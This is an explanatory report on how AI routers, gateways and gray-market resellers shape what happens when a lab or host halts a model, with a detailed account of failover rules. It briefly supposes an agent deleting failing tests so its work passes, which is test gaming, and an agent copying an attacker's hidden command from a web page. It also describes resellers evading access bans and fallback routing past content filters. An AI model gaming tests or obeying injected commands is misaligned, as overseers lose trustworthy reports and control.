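# Routers, resellers and automatic failover: what halting one AI provider does to access

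## The companies between a user and an AI model

Most software that uses a large AI model sends requests to a model running elsewhere. A coding assistant or a customer-service bot, for example, sends text over the internet to a model on another company's servers and waits for the reply. It makes these requests through an API (application programming interface), and each one includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill.

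Several companies can stand between a user and an AI model. A lab trains the model and controls its release. A host runs the model on its servers and answers requests for it. Labs usually host their own models, and the big cloud companies host models from many labs. "Provider" covers both labs and hosts. There may also be a router, a gateway or a reseller between the application and the host.

The companies between a user and an AI model matter little to the user until someone deliberately halts a model or a company, for example because a lab has found a dangerous fault or a government has ordered a stop. Users may then lose access to AI, or their requests may go to another company. Which happens depends a good deal on what each company along the path controls.

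### The path of one request

Suppose a small firm builds an application on Claude Opus 5, a model from the lab Anthropic, and reaches the model through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. The firm opens an OpenRouter account, buys credits and gets a key. OpenRouter advertises on its home page that customers can spend credits on any model or provider. The firm therefore needs no account with Anthropic, and has one supplier and one bill. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* compares OpenRouter to a retail store with many models on the shelf.

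When the application sends a request, OpenRouter picks a host. Its home page shows three for Claude Opus 5: Anthropic's own servers, Google, and Bedrock, the service through which Amazon runs other companies' models. According to *Uptime Optimization*, a page of OpenRouter's documentation, OpenRouter tracks response times and error rates at every provider and uses them to decide where to send requests. If one host fails, OpenRouter can try another without any change to the application.

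OpenRouter then presents its own credentials to the chosen host. The host runs the text through the model's weights (the very large set of numbers that training produces, which in effect is the model) and returns the answer by the same path. OpenRouter charges a percentage on top of the model's price, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026), and SiliconANGLE puts its share at about 5% of the spending that passes through. According to a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in OpenRouter, its early selling point was pooling small customers to get better deals on API credits from the providers.

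Anthropic controls the weights and decides who may run them. Google and Amazon hold copies with its permission. OpenRouter has working accounts with all three hosts. The small firm is a customer of OpenRouter, and its own key works only there. The host bills OpenRouter for the firm's usage, along with that of OpenRouter's many other customers.

A customer can also give OpenRouter the keys to its own provider accounts, which the router uses before the shared capacity it sells, according to IlSoftware.it's *Perché Stripe compra OpenRouter* (2026). That customer then has a relationship with both the provider and the router for the same model.

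A gateway does much the same job as a router, but it is software that an organization runs itself, with its own API keys. One example is OneAPI, an open-source program that puts the interfaces of many commercial providers into one format, manages the keys, routes requests and retries the ones that fail. An organization that runs it keeps a direct account with each provider, and its requests don't go through an outside router. The press and OpenRouter's own announcements often call OpenRouter a gateway too, which obscures a difference that matters in a halt. Unlike a gateway, which belongs to whoever installed it, a router is one company with millions of customers.

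### Telling a router from a gray-market reseller

Some sellers offer access to models without the lab's permission. These gray-market resellers are often called "shadow APIs" or "transfer stations," and they can look a lot like routers to customers, who pay, get a key and send requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, audited such services in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They needed a rule to distinguish these resellers from routers so they could decide which services to count.

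Their shadow API gives indirect access to closed frontier models, and it does so in regions where the official provider blocks access. They add two conditions. The service must sell access with credentials or credits that it issues itself, and it must not publicly document its upstream route, meaning where it sends the requests. They therefore leave out cloud channels such as Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models), routers that disclose their routing, with OpenRouter as the example, and self-run gateways that use the user's own credentials. Applied to all four kinds of channel, their criteria come out roughly like this:

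| Channel | Upstream route | Key that reaches the host | Legal entity | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized cloud channel | Public | The customer's own | Registered company | Those the lab allows |
| Router that discloses its route | Public | The router's, or the customer's own | Registered company | Those the lab allows |
| Self-run gateway | Chosen by the organization running it | The organization's own | The organization itself | Those the lab allows |
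| Gray-market reseller | Hidden | The reseller's | Typically an individual | Also those the lab bars |

The entries on regions are based on the rule Zhang and colleagues give for documented channels as a class, so they don't show how strictly any one company enforces it.

Zhang and colleagues list "user's own upstream key" as a mark of a documented channel, but by default OpenRouter sells its own credits and issues its own keys, just as a reseller does. It still counts as authorized because it names the providers behind it. That seems a sensible criterion. A lab knows that OpenRouter is its customer and can bargain with it, set conditions or close the account, whereas a reseller that hides its route may be using accounts that look like any other customer's. But the rule is a sampling rule for an audit, not a legal test. A service that openly named its upstream provider while selling into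 a barred country would fall outside it.

The two groups differ more sharply in legal identity. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers the team identified, and only one reseller held a valid corporate registration in China. Regional restrictions explain much of the demand for resellers. Users in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's official API directly, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from an unsupported country. The labs' terms forbid reselling API keys regardless of region.

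A reseller can't be distinguished from a company's own gateway by its software. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source aggregation systems, mainly OneAPI and its derivative NewAPI, the same kind of program that a company might install as an ordinary gateway. The difference is whose keys the software uses and who pays for them. A reseller also may not deliver the model it advertises, since 45.83% of the endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed a check of the model's identity.

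### Closed and open weights

Only the lab and the hosts it licenses have the weights of a closed-weight model. Claude Opus 5 is closed-weight, and Anthropic has approved the few hosts that offer it on OpenRouter. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so any company with enough chips can host one. More than 40 providers on OpenRouter offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish report on the router's weekly rankings.

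*The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026) gives internal figures from OpenRouter, where Walker is head of insights. Open-weight models account for about 60% of the router's weekly tokens (the units of text that providers count, each roughly a fragment of a word) but only 26% of the spending, because they are much cheaper. The lab that builds a model and the company that hosts it can also be in different countries. US-headquartered providers serve 44% of the tokens that go to Chinese-built models.

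Walker also reports that about 77% of requests go to models with more than one provider. He has a commercial interest in routers, and OpenRouter's customers presumably wanted a choice of providers, so the share among all AI users may well be lower. The other 23% or so of requests go to models with a single provider, and if that provider stops, the router has no other copy of the model to send them to.

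### How large the routers are

OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, 37% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Walker estimates that weekly volume grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion by late September 2026. OpenRouter (2026) reported 25 trillion a week in May 2026. When it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August, OpenRouter (2026) claimed more than 10 million developers and companies as users. According to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026), Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, and the platform had over 400 models from more than 80 providers.

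Token counts overstate the amount of work, though, because software agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, resend the same long text at every step. Keys that OpenRouter classes as "agentic", most of which belong to such agents, generated 76% of the October volume. *Industrialising Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that more than 85% of agents' tokens come from this repeated text.

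OpenRouter's share of worldwide AI use is harder to estimate, and the published figures disagree. Its co-founder Chris Clark expected about 28 trillion tokens in one week around the middle of 2026, which SaaStr equated with roughly 1% of all use worldwide. Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, gives a much higher estimate. Its *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* puts about the same volume at 15–30% of Google's total alone. Google's own count, which Heffernan quotes, was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, and OpenRouter's volume is about 4% of that. Menlo Ventures may have counted only part of Google's traffic. The lower estimate seems safer for mid-2026, though the share has probably risen since because OpenRouter has grown so fast.

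Most requests to AI models do not pass through OpenRouter. Many go straight from a lab's own application to the lab's servers, and some go through OpenRouter's competitors or self-run gateways, which no public count covers.

### What people mean by a halt

A halt is a deliberate stop, as opposed to an accidental outage, and the word covers acts with quite different reach.

A lab can withdraw a single model. If the model is closed-weight, the lab switches it off on its own servers and has the licensed hosts do the same. Its other models keep running.

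Taking a whole provider offline stops every model it hosts, whoever trained it. If Amazon shut down Bedrock, Claude Opus 5 would still be running at Anthropic and Google, but a model hosted only on Bedrock would become unavailable.

A provider can also cut off one customer by closing its account. The customer's key stops working, and the model keeps running for everyone else. The path of the request matters most in this case. Anthropic can close the account of a firm that buys from it directly, but a firm that buys through OpenRouter has no Anthropic account to close, so only OpenRouter can cut off that firm alone. Anthropic could close OpenRouter's account instead, but that would block this route for every OpenRouter customer, most of whom Anthropic had no reason to cut off. Their requests for Claude might still reach the copies hosted by Google and Amazon, unless those companies closed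 OpenRouter's accounts too.

People who want a halt have different aims. Some want to stop a particular model, perhaps because it has a fault that other models lack. Others want to stop anyone from buying a certain capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's software, from any model. Others want less use of AI altogether. To judge whether a halt achieves the first aim, one only has to check whether requests still reach that model. Judging the second requires looking at what all the other models can do, and judging the third requires counting AI traffic everywhere.

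If Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 5.5 from every host because it was too good at finding such flaws, requests for it would fail. But if another model on the router were as good at the task, customers could still buy the same capability by changing the model name in their requests.

Withdrawing Opus 5.5 would barely reduce total use of OpenRouter. According to DonanımHaber, the model handled 6.55 trillion tokens there in one week of autumn 2026. The six models for which DonanımHaber gives numbers handled about 158 trillion between them, so Opus 5.5 accounted for at most about 4% of OpenRouter's tokens. Total use would fall by that much only if none of its users switched to another model. The share of spending lost would be larger, since closed models take about three quarters of what OpenRouter's customers spend.

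## Three views of what halting one provider does

Many people expect users of a withdrawn model to switch to another almost at once, so that a halt mainly causes displacement, the movement of use from the halted provider to the remaining ones. Others think this switching hardly matters, because the purpose of the halt was to remove the model, and customers can no longer get it from any company. Analysts who study outages worry that trouble at one provider will spread to the rest.

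### Users go elsewhere

A firm that buys through a router can switch to other suppliers without a new contract. Comparable models also exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* makes this argument to customers who had just lost a model. Kilo sells coding tools and runs a router with more than 500 models. It published the post in June 2026, after Anthropic pulled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US export-control order. The post says the frontier "didn't disappear" when the two models did. Kilo recommends four replacements: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and open-weight models from NVIDIA and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Moonshot AI. It had compared GPT-5.5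 with Fable 5 before the order and found them similar at coding.

Kilo makes money when customers switch instead of waiting, but by its own figures at least one replacement scored lower than Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and MiniMax M3 scored 59.0%. Kilo also reports that M3 became its users' third most popular model on OpenRouter after the news broke. But M3 had launched only that month and was very cheap, so some users may have chosen it for those reasons instead.

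Anthropic made a similar argument while complying with the order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order apparently rested on a demonstration in which Fable 5 found flaws in a piece of software, and other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, anyone who wanted that ability could still buy it from OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had reason to play down what Fable 5 added, but outsiders could in principle check the claim by giving the same code to other models.

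Zilan Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that closing a single customer's account doesn't meaningfully deny access either. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studies the gray-market resellers that give people in China access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer there. Some people supply accounts, others run the service that forwards requests, and others sell to customers, but almost nobody runs the whole chain. Closing an account therefore removes one replaceable part, and Qian says a new service can be running within hours.

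The lab also can't tell who wrote a request that comes through a reseller, because it arrives from the reseller's address. A ban therefore applies to the reseller's account instead of the person. Qian thinks the methods that work for a programmer in China could work just as well for a terrorist, which makes this a safety problem and not only a commercial one.

She grants that blocking raises the cost of access but argues that this creates a market for anyone who can lower it. She says each new control has produced a business in evading it, including the identity check with a live selfie that Anthropic began using for some customers in April 2026. Her sources include informal conversations, and she gives no measured case of a reseller returning after a ban, so "within hours" is best read as an informed observer's estimate.

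### The halted model is gone

Routers and gray-market resellers don't hold the weights of a closed-weight model, so once its lab has withdrawn it from every host, requests for it fail no matter which company sends them. Replacing a closed account, which a reseller may be able to do in hours, doesn't restore access to the model.

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out in detail how a lab that controls access to its model could use that control. They wanted labs to be ready for dangers that come to light only after release. The lab can block particular users, limit how many answers the model gives per hour, remove features or forbid certain uses, and it can shut the model down as a last resort.

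One of their invented scenarios shows how they thought a restriction should work. Agents built on a company's model have been trying to destabilize a small country's government, and a global network of them has been hunting for computer chip trade secrets. The company cuts the number of prompts customers can send per hour. It exempts safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and contacts any other safety-critical customers about falling back on other systems.

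On this view, switching to another system is part of the plan. O'Brien and colleagues tell labs to define fallback options for customers in advance and put them in place when a restriction begins. A halt does less harm when customers have an alternative, which may make a lab more willing to order a halt. Someone who holds this view could therefore welcome a good deal of switching.

The argument depends on the lab keeping control of access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models, for which they say their restrictions are "largely unenforceable." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says there is no way to recall every copy of a model once anyone can download its weights. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a company that pulls a model for safety reasons may fall behind competitors that don't. They recommend that labs, regulators and standards bodies agree on a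 common approach.

Customers noticed when Fable 5 went offline. The law firm Steptoe warned that a team that had standardized on one model had just seen how it could disappear indefinitely and without warning. Even Kilo, which was enthusiastic about substitutes, told its readers that the most capable coding model ever made widely available was gone. The suspension was short. Willison (2026) reproduces a 30 June notice in which Anthropic said that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day.

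### Trouble spreads to the others

A customer who switches from one AI company to another may still depend on much of the same equipment. Luke Kehoe is lead analyst at Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects users' reports of failing internet services. His report, which IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes, divides an AI service into four layers:

- the product that users see
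- the provider's own systems for logging users in, choosing a model and sharing out capacity
- the computing, storage and networks of a large cloud company
- the systems that connect users to the service, such as address lookup, bot protection and authentication

A fault in any layer can look the same to the user, and a fault in a shared layer can affect several companies. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, Downdetector received more than 315,000 reports from the United States, and ChatGPT was among the services that had problems. Kehoe, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), concludes that AI is becoming a deeper single point of failure than the cloud alone, because companies take on the AI provider's risks as well as the cloud's.

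Kehoe's figures only partly support this. He counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counted as a major disruption if a service had more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, which looks more like one company struggling with its own rapid growth than like failures spreading between companies.

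Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, is more concerned about what providers don't disclose. He spoke to ITPro for *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* after the three companies had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. He said that when several large providers fail together and nobody has established a common cause, customers can't judge how concentrated the risk is or how likely it is to happen again. Rivals can have close ties. Anthropic, for example, has a deal to rent all the computing capacity of a data center owned by SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Dai still advises companies to use several models, so he evidently expects some to keep working when others fail.

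An outage could also spread between companies that share no equipment, if the traffic leaving one is more than the others can handle. Mark Tauschek describes how this might happen in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*. When a provider fails, applications keep resending their requests, and gateways and users redirect theirs to its competitors. The extra traffic could overload a competitor just as everyone starts to rely on it. Long-running agents make this worse, since one failed request can interrupt minutes of work and leave changes half-finished.

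Tauschek, of Info-Tech Research Group, presents this as a possibility. An earlier Claude outage, during a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, offers slight evidence for it. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggested that the influx of new users might help explain the failure.

Kehoe, Dai and Tauschek all wrote about accidents. Applying their argument to deliberate halts takes some care, because a lab that switches off one model doesn't damage a cloud company's network and may free some chips for its other models. The worry seems strongest when a halt takes a whole provider offline, especially if that provider hosts other labs' models.

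### What people want the halt to do

People who expect displacement and people who expect removal disagree largely because they have different aims in mind. Qian is judging an attempt to keep certain people from using a model that everyone else can still buy. If Anthropic withdrew Claude altogether, the resellers she describes would have nothing to forward, and nothing in her article implies otherwise. Her argument does count directly against blocking particular users, one of the tools that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. If she is right, it is the weakest tool on their list.

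Kilo and Steptoe don't disagree about the facts either. A model disappeared, and people who relied on it needed another. Kilo's customers wanted working code, so with a good substitute the halt was only an inconvenience for them. If the lab had instead withdrawn the model because of a fault that GPT-5.5 didn't share, it would have wanted those customers to move to GPT-5.5.

The views conflict when the aim is to deny people a capability that other models may also have. The debate over Fable 5 was partly about this, and critics of the order made two arguments that are in some tension. Anthropic said other models could already do what had alarmed the government. A group of security experts complained that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders," in an open letter quoted by Steptoe. Both could be true, since finding a few minor flaws is only a small part of what defenders do.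 But a critic who uses both arguments has to say which tasks the other models do equally well and which they don't.

People who worry about trouble spreading are mostly thinking of the customers of companies that nobody meant to halt. Their point about overload assumes displacement, since a competitor gets extra traffic only if users switch to it. It is also compatible with removal, because a halt could take a dangerous model out of use and still slow down everyone else's AI for a week. Whoever ordered the halt would have to decide whether removing the model was worth the slowdown.

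### The facts in dispute

Evidence on six questions could make one view or another more plausible, though it can't settle what a halt ought to achieve.

1. What happens to a request when its provider stops? A router may send it to another host of the same model (provider failover) or to a different model (model fallback). Displacement is fast only if software does this automatically and the work in progress survives the move. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of routing systems, claims that existing gateways pass on the current message without the conversation before it, which would leave the new model with little idea of what it was doing.

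2. Which copies of the model does the halt reach? The case for removal needs every licensed host to stop, because failover will find any host that doesn't. It also needs the weights to have stayed out of public hands.

3. Can the remaining models do the same work? If they can, users lose little and a halt does little to deny anyone a capability. Tauschek warns companies against assuming that models are interchangeable and advises them to test a backup on their real prompts and tools before they need it.

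4. Do the remaining providers have room for the extra traffic? Displaced requests have to run on somebody's chips. If the remaining providers are nearly full, some of the displaced use will simply fail, and their existing customers may suffer as well.

5. How much do gray-market resellers change? Qian's argument depends on barred customers getting back in quickly and at a price they will pay. It also matters whether they get the model they asked for, given how many resellers' endpoints failed the identity check in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

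6. Can anyone make the companies in between stop too? If a government can halt labs, hosts and routers together, users have fewer places to go, and a halt has a better chance of denying them a capability. More bystanders would then lose service as well. If resellers or foreign hosts stay out of reach, some displacement will continue whatever the large companies do.

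## How automatic failover moves requests to another provider

A router or gateway detects only that a provider has returned an error or failed to answer, not why. It then applies rules that engineers wrote for accidental outages. Whether a deliberate halt moves users to another provider therefore depends partly on whether it looks enough like an outage to trigger those rules.

Every reply from a web service carries a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success. Codes in the 400s usually mean there is a problem with the request or the account behind it. A 401 means the service rejected the key, a 403 means the account lacks permission for the request, a 404 means the requested model does not exist, and a 429 means the customer has sent too much too fast. Codes in the 500s mean something has gone wrong at the provider's end.

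### From a failed request to the next provider

Products differ in the details, but the full procedure has six steps.

1. Send the request and start a clock. If no answer arrives within a set time, the timeout, the software counts the attempt as a failure.

2. Classify the error. Some errors pass by themselves. OpenAI tells customers who get a 500 to wait briefly and try again, and describes a 503 as a temporary overload. A 404 is different. Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, tells users not to resend a request after a 404 unless they have changed something.

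3. Retry after a delay. The delay usually grows with each attempt, and many programs add a small random amount so that thousands of customers don't all resend at the same instant.

4. Stop trying a provider that keeps failing. Engineers call this a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the power to a faulty circuit. While the breaker is open, new requests skip that provider and lose no time waiting for it.

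5. Choose where to send the request instead. This can be another host of the same model (provider failover) or a different model (model fallback).

6. Test the first provider again later. If it answers, the breaker closes and the traffic returns.

### OpenRouter's two layers

According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, provider failover is on by default, but customers can turn it off. Model fallback is off until the customer lists other models in order of preference. OpenRouter explains in a blog post on failover that fallback changes which model answers, and that only the customer can make that decision.

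Besides speed and errors, OpenRouter weighs each host's price and how often it turns requests away for lack of capacity, all measured from recent traffic. It divides most requests among the hosts that rate close to the best, and if a request fails, it picks again from the remaining hosts.

OpenRouter publishes no threshold for its version of a circuit breaker. A host whose errors are far worse than those of the model's other hosts gets no traffic until it recovers. This comparison can identify one host that has stopped, but it doesn't help when all of the model's hosts have stopped. Hosts that are far behind the others, but not far enough to be cut off, keep a small share of requests so that OpenRouter can detect when they improve.

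The blog post describes an older, simpler rule. OpenRouter first tries hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds, choosing among them at random, with each host's chance proportional to one over the square of its price. Suppose three healthy hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of first attempts. If the cheapest host fails, OpenRouter tries it last, and the $2 host gets 69% of first attempts and the $3 host 31%. Almost three quarters of the traffic moves to another host without any action by customers.

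Customers can limit failover by allowing only certain hosts, blocking others or forbidding backups altogether. OpenRouter warns that each restriction leaves fewer hosts to fall back on. A firm whose contracts permit only one host gets an error when that host stops.

With model fallback, OpenRouter normally tries every host of the first model before any host of the second. It goes through the customer's list of models once and, if the last one fails too, returns that model's error. A customer can instead have each request go to whichever listed model is fastest or cheapest at the time. That customer is already using several labs' models interchangeably and might not notice if one became unavailable.

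OpenRouter recommends that every project start with a configuration that tries a Claude model first, then falls back to one from OpenAI, then one from Google. So a small firm that copied these settings would already have backups from two other labs. OpenRouter says customers pay only for the attempt that succeeds, though it admits that some have reported being charged for failed ones.

A router can fail too. In August 2025 a database outage took OpenRouter's routing down for about 50 minutes. The many hosts it routes to would not have helped customers who had no other way to reach them.

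### A self-run gateway and a managed platform

LiteLLM, a gateway that organizations run themselves, can group several copies of a model under one name, called a "model group." It retries failed requests within that group. If all the retries fail, it sends the request to another group, but only if the organization has named one, as LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* explains. The second group may hold the same model at another host or a different lab's model, so the organization decides whether it gets provider failover, model fallback or both.

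LiteLLM's circuit breaker, called a "cooldown," stops sending requests to a copy for a set period after it has failed a set number of times. LiteLLM's *Router* gives the default period as 60 seconds in one place and 1 second in another, so a careful administrator would set it explicitly. According to the same guide, LiteLLM retries immediately after most errors but waits longer between successive retries after a rate limit.

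The gateway also checks that the person or program making the request is allowed to use the backup model and has enough budget left for it. Earlier releases didn't check access, so an employee whose key covered only OpenAI's models could get an answer from Claude during an OpenAI outage.

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, makes these choices for the customer and switches between only two hosts. When a request to an OpenAI model fails, Agentforce sends it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, according to Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up*. If 40% or more of the traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds, a circuit breaker sends all traffic to Azure. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered.

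Agentforce also guards against slow answers. If a reply is late, it sends a second copy of the request without cancelling the first, and uses whichever answer arrives first. This shortens the user's wait but may give a struggling provider more work. Salesforce credits the design with 99.99% availability but gives no measurements to support the figure. In the undated post, Salesforce says that support for Anthropic's and Google's models is coming soon and that customers will "eventually" be able to fall back to a different model.

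### One request in numbers

LiteLLM's documentation contains a sample configuration with a 10-second timeout and three retries. Suppose a firm uses it and its provider stops responding. The first attempt and the three retries each take 10 seconds to fail, so the request goes to the backup model after 40 seconds. If that model answers in 5 seconds, the user has waited 45 seconds for an answer that normally takes 5.

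If the firm's own application times out after 30 seconds, the user gets an error even though a working backup was next in line. LiteLLM warns about this. Triton AI's sample settings are even slower, with a 60-second timeout and two retries, so a program could spend three minutes, plus the delays between attempts, on a provider that doesn't respond.

Failover takes much less time when a provider refuses requests immediately. If each error comes back in a fifth of a second, four attempts take under a second. A clean withdrawal could therefore move users faster than an outage does, provided the software switches providers when it gets a refusal.

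The breaker matters more when there are many requests. In the same sample, a copy that fails more than three times goes into cooldown for 30 seconds. Suppose the firm sends ten requests a second and has one copy of its main model and one backup. For the first 10 seconds after the provider stops responding, no requests move to the backup because none has timed out yet. The fourth failure comes at 10.3 seconds and opens the breaker. By then about 100 requests are stuck, and nearly all of them go to the backup as each reaches its 10-second timeout. New requests go straight to the backup.

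At about 40 seconds the cooldown ends, and the gateway starts sending requests to the silent provider again. It takes about 10 more seconds to detect that the provider is still not responding. While the provider stays silent, about three quarters of requests move at once and the rest move after a 10-second wait. An organization can avoid most of that waiting by turning on LiteLLM's background health checks. These send test requests at regular intervals, so the gateway doesn't have to rely on customers' requests to detect a failure, and they keep a failed copy out of use until a later check succeeds.

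Salesforce's percentages give a different pattern. The table assumes steady traffic, no earlier failures and a 60-second window that slides forward continuously.

| Share of OpenAI requests failing | Time until the breaker opens | Share moved to Azure before | Share moved to Azure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 seconds | 100%, each after failing once | 100%, directly |
| 50% | 48 seconds | 50%, each after failing once | 100%, directly |
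| 30% | It never opens | 30%, each after failing once | Not applicable |

In the second row, the open breaker reroutes even the half of requests that would have succeeded at OpenAI. In the third, Agentforce keeps sending requests to OpenAI and reroutes each one that fails.

Withdrawing a single model could easily look like the third row. If OpenAI withdrew a model that handled 20% of Agentforce's requests while Azure kept it, the breaker would stay closed, because it counts all of OpenAI's traffic together. Each request for the withdrawn model would fail at OpenAI and then succeed at Azure, with a slight delay for users.

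### Whether a withdrawal sets off the same rules

An outage typically produces a timeout, a 429 error or an error in the 500s, and all the products here respond to at least some of these by sending the request to another provider. A withdrawn model may instead produce a 404 error, and companies are much less consistent about documenting what happens then.

| Product | Documented triggers | Is 404 among them? | Where the request goes |
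|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, provider failover | Timeouts, 429, 500s | Not named | Another host of the same model |
| OpenRouter, model fallback | "Any error," with outages, rate limits, overlong prompts and moderation flags as examples | Not named | The next model on the customer's list |
| LiteLLM, general fallback | Any error | Yes, by implication | Whatever backup the organization has named |
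| Salesforce, Agentforce | 401, 403, 404, 500s | Yes | The same model on Azure |

OpenRouter's documentation and blog post don't quite agree on which errors trigger model fallback. The documentation says any error can by default. The blog post says only errors that OpenRouter has classified as eligible do, and that OpenRouter returns a 400, the code for a malformed request, directly to the customer. It is unclear whether a 404 is eligible.

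LiteLLM's *Error Reference* is clearer because it separates retries from fallbacks. It advises against retrying a 404, since the model would still be missing. But the general fallback covers every error without its own rule, so the request should go to the backup anyway.

Failover code that a customer writes may be less thorough. *Treat upstream catalogs as mutable*, by the developer yongrean, describes an agent that began failing on every cycle. OpenRouter had removed the free version of a small Google model, and requests for it now returned a 404 with the message "No endpoints found." The agent's fallback didn't catch this error because the developer had written it to catch documented failures. A version of OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* from around the same time leaves 404 out of its list of codes.

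This is one developer's experience with one free model, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that a named backup may not work. LiteLLM tells administrators to test fallbacks by causing a real provider error in an environment that customers don't use. Testing only a rate limit, however, wouldn't show whether the fallback works when a model is withdrawn. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, may have a similar gap. An unofficial guide from Molt Founders lists rate limits, timeouts, rejected keys and server errors as OpenClaw's triggers for changing model, but doesn't mention 404 errors.

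The lab or host has some control over this, because it chooses which error to return. A 503 means the model should be back soon, so it encourages retries and triggers most failover rules. A 404 discourages retries, but it may leave some customers without service until a person changes the model name. A lab could help its users move smoothly to other models by announcing in advance which code they will get. That notice may be short, however. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's policy on retiring models, allows a faster shutdown for safety or compliance reasons, with "as much notice as reasonably possible."

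Cutting off a single customer probably looks different, because requests from a closed account would normally return a 401 or 403 error. Salesforce and the OpenClaw guide both list these codes as failover triggers. If OpenAI blocked Salesforce's key, Agentforce would treat this as an outage and send the requests to Azure, so Microsoft would also have to act to cut Salesforce off.

Some models have a separate filter that blocks a request and returns an error, and OpenRouter responds to this error by trying the next model on the list. Its blog post suggests an unfiltered model as the backup for such cases. If the model itself writes a refusal, OpenRouter counts the reply as a success and doesn't try another model. When a lab relies on a separate filter to withhold a capability, its customers' software may therefore send the blocked requests to another model.

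Failover also works less well in the middle of an answer. Most applications show text as the model produces it, and the router sends the success code with the first words. If the provider then stops, the router can only add an error at the end. LiteLLM cautions against assuming that a backup can restart the answer invisibly once the application has used part of it. A person who gets half an answer can ask again, but an agent may already have acted on that half.

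### What an agent keeps when its model changes

The model inside an agent keeps no memory between steps, so the program that runs the agent resends the instructions and transcript each time. The program also carries out the actions the model requests, and it holds the passwords and the list of tools the agent may use. The files the agent is editing are on a disk or in an online account. The choice of provider can also be set outside the model, as in the Hermes agent from Nous Research, which keeps its order of providers in a settings file.

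When the program switches to a different model, nearly everything else stays where it was. The new model receives the old transcript and continues with the same tools.

Switching providers can lose the first model's reasoning. Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and labs encrypt it before giving it to the customer. Another provider can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it when a backup takes over. In OpenAI's format a readable summary remains, but in Anthropic's the whole block of reasoning is removed. The backup model still receives a record of what the first model did, but may have to work out why.

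Programs can also leave the transcript with the provider and send only a reference to the previous response. A different lab couldn't use that reference, so the program would need its own copy of the conversation. *ContinuityBench* may be describing this situation when it claims that gateways pass on the latest message without the conversation before it. The claim doesn't fit programs that send the full transcript with every call. Salesforce says it adjusts how many turns of the conversation it gives the new model.

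This matters when the reason for the halt is that an agent is doing harm. For example, an agent that maintains a firm's software might have started deleting the tests its code fails, so that the remaining tests all pass.

If training gave the model this habit, the fault is in the weights, and provider failover doesn't fix it because the next host runs the same weights. Model fallback removes the fault if the new model doesn't share it. However, the deleted tests are still missing, and in the transcript, deleting them still looks like a normal part of the job. The new model might notice that they are missing and restore them, or it might follow its predecessor's example.

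Halting a model doesn't remove the cause of the trouble if the model is fine and the fault lies in the text it was given. The instructions might carelessly tell the agent to get the tests passing by any means, or the agent might have copied into its notes a command that an attacker hid in a web page. The replacement model will read the same instructions or notes. It may ignore the faulty text, or it may be easier to mislead than the model it replaced.

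For faults of this second kind, it is more reliable to intervene at the program that runs the agent, or at the keys and tools it depends on. An organization that sends all of an agent's requests through LiteLLM can cancel the agent's key there. LiteLLM then rejects every request without contacting a provider, so no provider failure triggers a fallback. An administrator can also switch off fallbacks for a single key, so that an agent using it stops when its model stops. Few people would choose this setting before they needed it, because it also stops the agent during ordinary outages.

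## Which copies of a model a halt reaches

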